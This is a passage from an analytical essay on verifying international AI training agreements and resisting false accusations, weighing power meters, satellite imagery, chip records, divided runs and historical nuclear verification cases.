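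Some lawful work can draw power in the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluation of models and servers that only read users' prompts, both of which may repeat the same calculation at regular intervals. The rhythm also reveals little about the size of a run. If an agreement allows small training runs, a lawful run could trigger the detector, and the accuser could claim it was a large one. Nobody knows how often lawful work would trigger the detector, because the study used simulated power and had not checked its model of inference against real measurements.

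Ordinary utility records are too coarse for this method. The simulated meter has to take at least two readings a second, but a utility that stores one reading every 15 minutes averages over about 900 one-second training steps. The best protection against a false accusation about what the chips were used for is a sensor that both sides trust and that was already running at the time.

Witnesses may not settle these questions either, because people in a secret project often know only their own part. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes a man who ran the plutonium purification shop at a Soviet weapons complex. His staff passed the material on in a box without knowing how much plutonium was in it. A data-centre technician could likewise describe every rack in a hall without knowing what researchers in another city were running on them.

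### Falsehoods that agree

If an accuser falsifies every channel so that they all agree, cross-checking will find no contradiction. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that attackers who exploit a grid's configuration can introduce errors into its estimated state and still get past the checks for bad readings.

Partial agreement can be even more misleading. Suppose the site in the constructed case again has 33,000 accelerators, but the accuser has made the chip records, cooling evidence and staff evidence indicate 100,000. Only the meter is accurate. If investigators remove one channel at a time, as process engineers do, the conflict disappears when they remove the meter. The method would therefore identify the accurate meter as faulty. Counting how many channels agree is useless if one party could have produced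 most of them.

An accuser seldom controls every source of evidence. To make records from the utility, the satellite companies and the hardware suppliers all agree, the accuser would have to tamper with each organisation's archive and rely on its employees to stay silent. Investigators should therefore give the most weight to records that the accuser could not have altered, even if they are less precise than those in the accuser's dossier.

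*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes building this independence into an agreement through six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance without the others. The paper expects that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research has advanced considerably. National intelligence already exists, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it, and in a false accusation the accuser supplies it.

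Sources that copy one another are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if an accusation is true as if it is false. Four independent reports would multiply the odds that the accusation is true by 81, while four articles repeating one official's remark would multiply them only by three. Newspapers in Singapore and India both reported the accusation that DeepSeek had used banned chips, but both printed Reuters' account of what a single unnamed official said.

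Technical estimates can also depend on one another. The Federation of American Scientists took its power range for Colossus 1 from Epoch AI's calculations, so its range does not independently confirm Epoch's. Shared mistakes can reveal such copying, as when a trade publication repeated an incorrect percentage from Meta's table of interruptions.

### Small sites and divided runs

Outside observation works best for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit for satellite images mainly on a classifier by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This shows that small sites are harder to find, but four sites are too few to show how much harder. Even a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss all four about once in 16 attempts. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge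 that intelligence agencies may do better.

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect the difference.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
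| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Similar units serve 43% of American commercial buildings |

A single rack could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would fit in almost any commercial building, so a building's lack of special cooling would not be evidence against a false accusation. Electricity use can be ambiguous even at much larger sites, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

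The 10 MW limit applies only to searches for unknown sites. Once the accuser gives an address, an inspector can look inside a small building as easily as a large one, and probably finish sooner. A vague accusation is much harder to answer. If the accuser says only that the accused has 100,000 accelerators somewhere, sales data cannot refute the claim, because Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times the alleged 100,000.

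An accuser could also claim that the work took place at several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places may be able to jointly carry out a large run. If the 100,000 accelerators in the constructed case were divided among 40 sites, each site would need only 6 to 7 MW. Any of the 40 could be a lawful small data centre, and confirming that one exists would be weak evidence that the others took part in the same run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks), describes a run spread over firms or jurisdictions as a problem of accounting and attribution. Investigators would need records from every company or government involved, and some might refuse.

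Dividing a run does not reduce its total electricity use, however, and the 40 sites together would still have used several hundred gigawatt-hours in 90 days. They would also have had to exchange training results over outside networks, whereas in a single data centre this traffic stays inside the building. A false accuser has good reason not to name the sites, because investigators could check all 40 and might find one that had no power or was still under construction.

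### When the ratios change

A comparison between electricity use and output is valid only for a particular technology. American analysts used such a comparison to study Soviet uranium enrichment in the late 1950s. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply of a plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes by pumping a uranium gas through many porous barriers. The analysts wanted this estimate because they took a plant's output to be "directly proportional" to its electricity use.

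Reeves started from a magazine photograph of the regional grid's control room. Soviet censors had covered the names and meters on the wall diagram, but he recognised one hydroelectric station by the arrangement of its transmission lines. He then identified the other stations using 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from former prisoners of war and visiting delegations, and balloon photographs. The published references had all passed through Soviet censorship, so the foreign visitors' reports and the balloon photographs were valuable as independent checks. In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

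In the same study, Reeves found that another complex, near Nizhnyaya Tura, used up to 100 MW, but he could not determine its purpose. It turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

To work out a plant's output from its power use, an analyst must also know how much electricity the process needs. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that Soviet engineers could not copy the American plants and had to design their own, and that interpreting photographs of the Soviet plants took months. The Soviet Union later replaced diffusion with centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the isotopes. Modern centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment. An analyst who still assumed diffusion would therefore estimate a 20 MW centrifuge plant's output at about 2% of the real figure. Lowenhaupt's account of the Urals ends in 1959, so it doesn't show whether American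 analysts made this mistake.

If an alleged AI site has too little power, a false accuser could use this history to claim that the accused has a secret chip that needs much less. Investigators can't rule out every future invention, but they can estimate how large the improvement would have to be. Among the sites Epoch AI has studied, power per unit of computing capacity differs by a factor of about four. An accusation that required a fiftyfold improvement would need evidence of the chip itself. A twofold improvement would be much harder to dismiss, since switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles the rated speed of a GB200 without new hardware.

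A given amount of electricity produces the same amount of heat in any chip, but the cooling equipment can look very different. In November 1945, according to Bukharin, the physicist Igor Kurchatov warned that steam from cooling towers would reveal the first Soviet plutonium complex and urged the government to build it beside a lake instead. An analyst who searched the finished site for cooling towers might have concluded that it produced no heat. So the claim that an accused state has hidden its heat is sometimes true, although here an investigator could have checked the lake for intakes and warm water.

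Better algorithms may also move future disputes to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect developers to need less and less computation to build a dangerous model, so that governments would have to lower the legal limit. Accusations would then involve buildings whose cooling and power look ordinary from outside, and investigators would have to rely more on supplier records and inspections.

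### How much doubt to accept

Someone must decide how much disagreement between channels justifies rejecting a dossier. In the constructed case, with reliable meter readings, lowering the threshold from three times the honest error to twice that error would expose chip records inflated by a factor of as little as 1.33, down from 1.5. But up to 46% of honest dossiers could come under suspicion, instead of 3%. The threshold cannot be chosen on statistics alone, because it depends on whether a government is more afraid of rejecting a true accusation or believing a false one.

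Routine monitoring involves a similar choice. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. If each had a power meter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one innocent site would come under suspicion. A higher alarm threshold would protect that operator but miss more real violations.

Nuclear negotiators faced such a decision in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have required inspections. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared from inspectors, and neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year left out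 underground tests.

Technical uncertainty also gave opponents of a nuclear test ban an argument. A large underground cavity can muffle the seismic signal of an explosion, so a country could in principle hide a test. Daley describes opponents stressing the assumptions under which this would work best, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. In a dispute over AI training, an accuser could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding heat or dividing a training run as a reason to doubt the accused, and no amount of evidence would satisfy a government that demanded proof against all of them.

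More access would reduce the doubt, but an innocent state may have good reasons to refuse it. The same cluster can serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector checking one training run might learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. That would discourage cheating, but it would also help a false accuser, who could force the accused state to choose between exposing its secrets and appearing guilty.

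Daley proposes that inspected states should be able to check what information the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. He also wants the parties to test their monitoring methods together and agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach. If they also set the standard of proof in advance, neither side could adjust it to suit a particular dossier. Seismic experts took two decades to do comparable work for the later nuclear test-ban treaty, and Daley thinks an AI agreement cannot wait that long.
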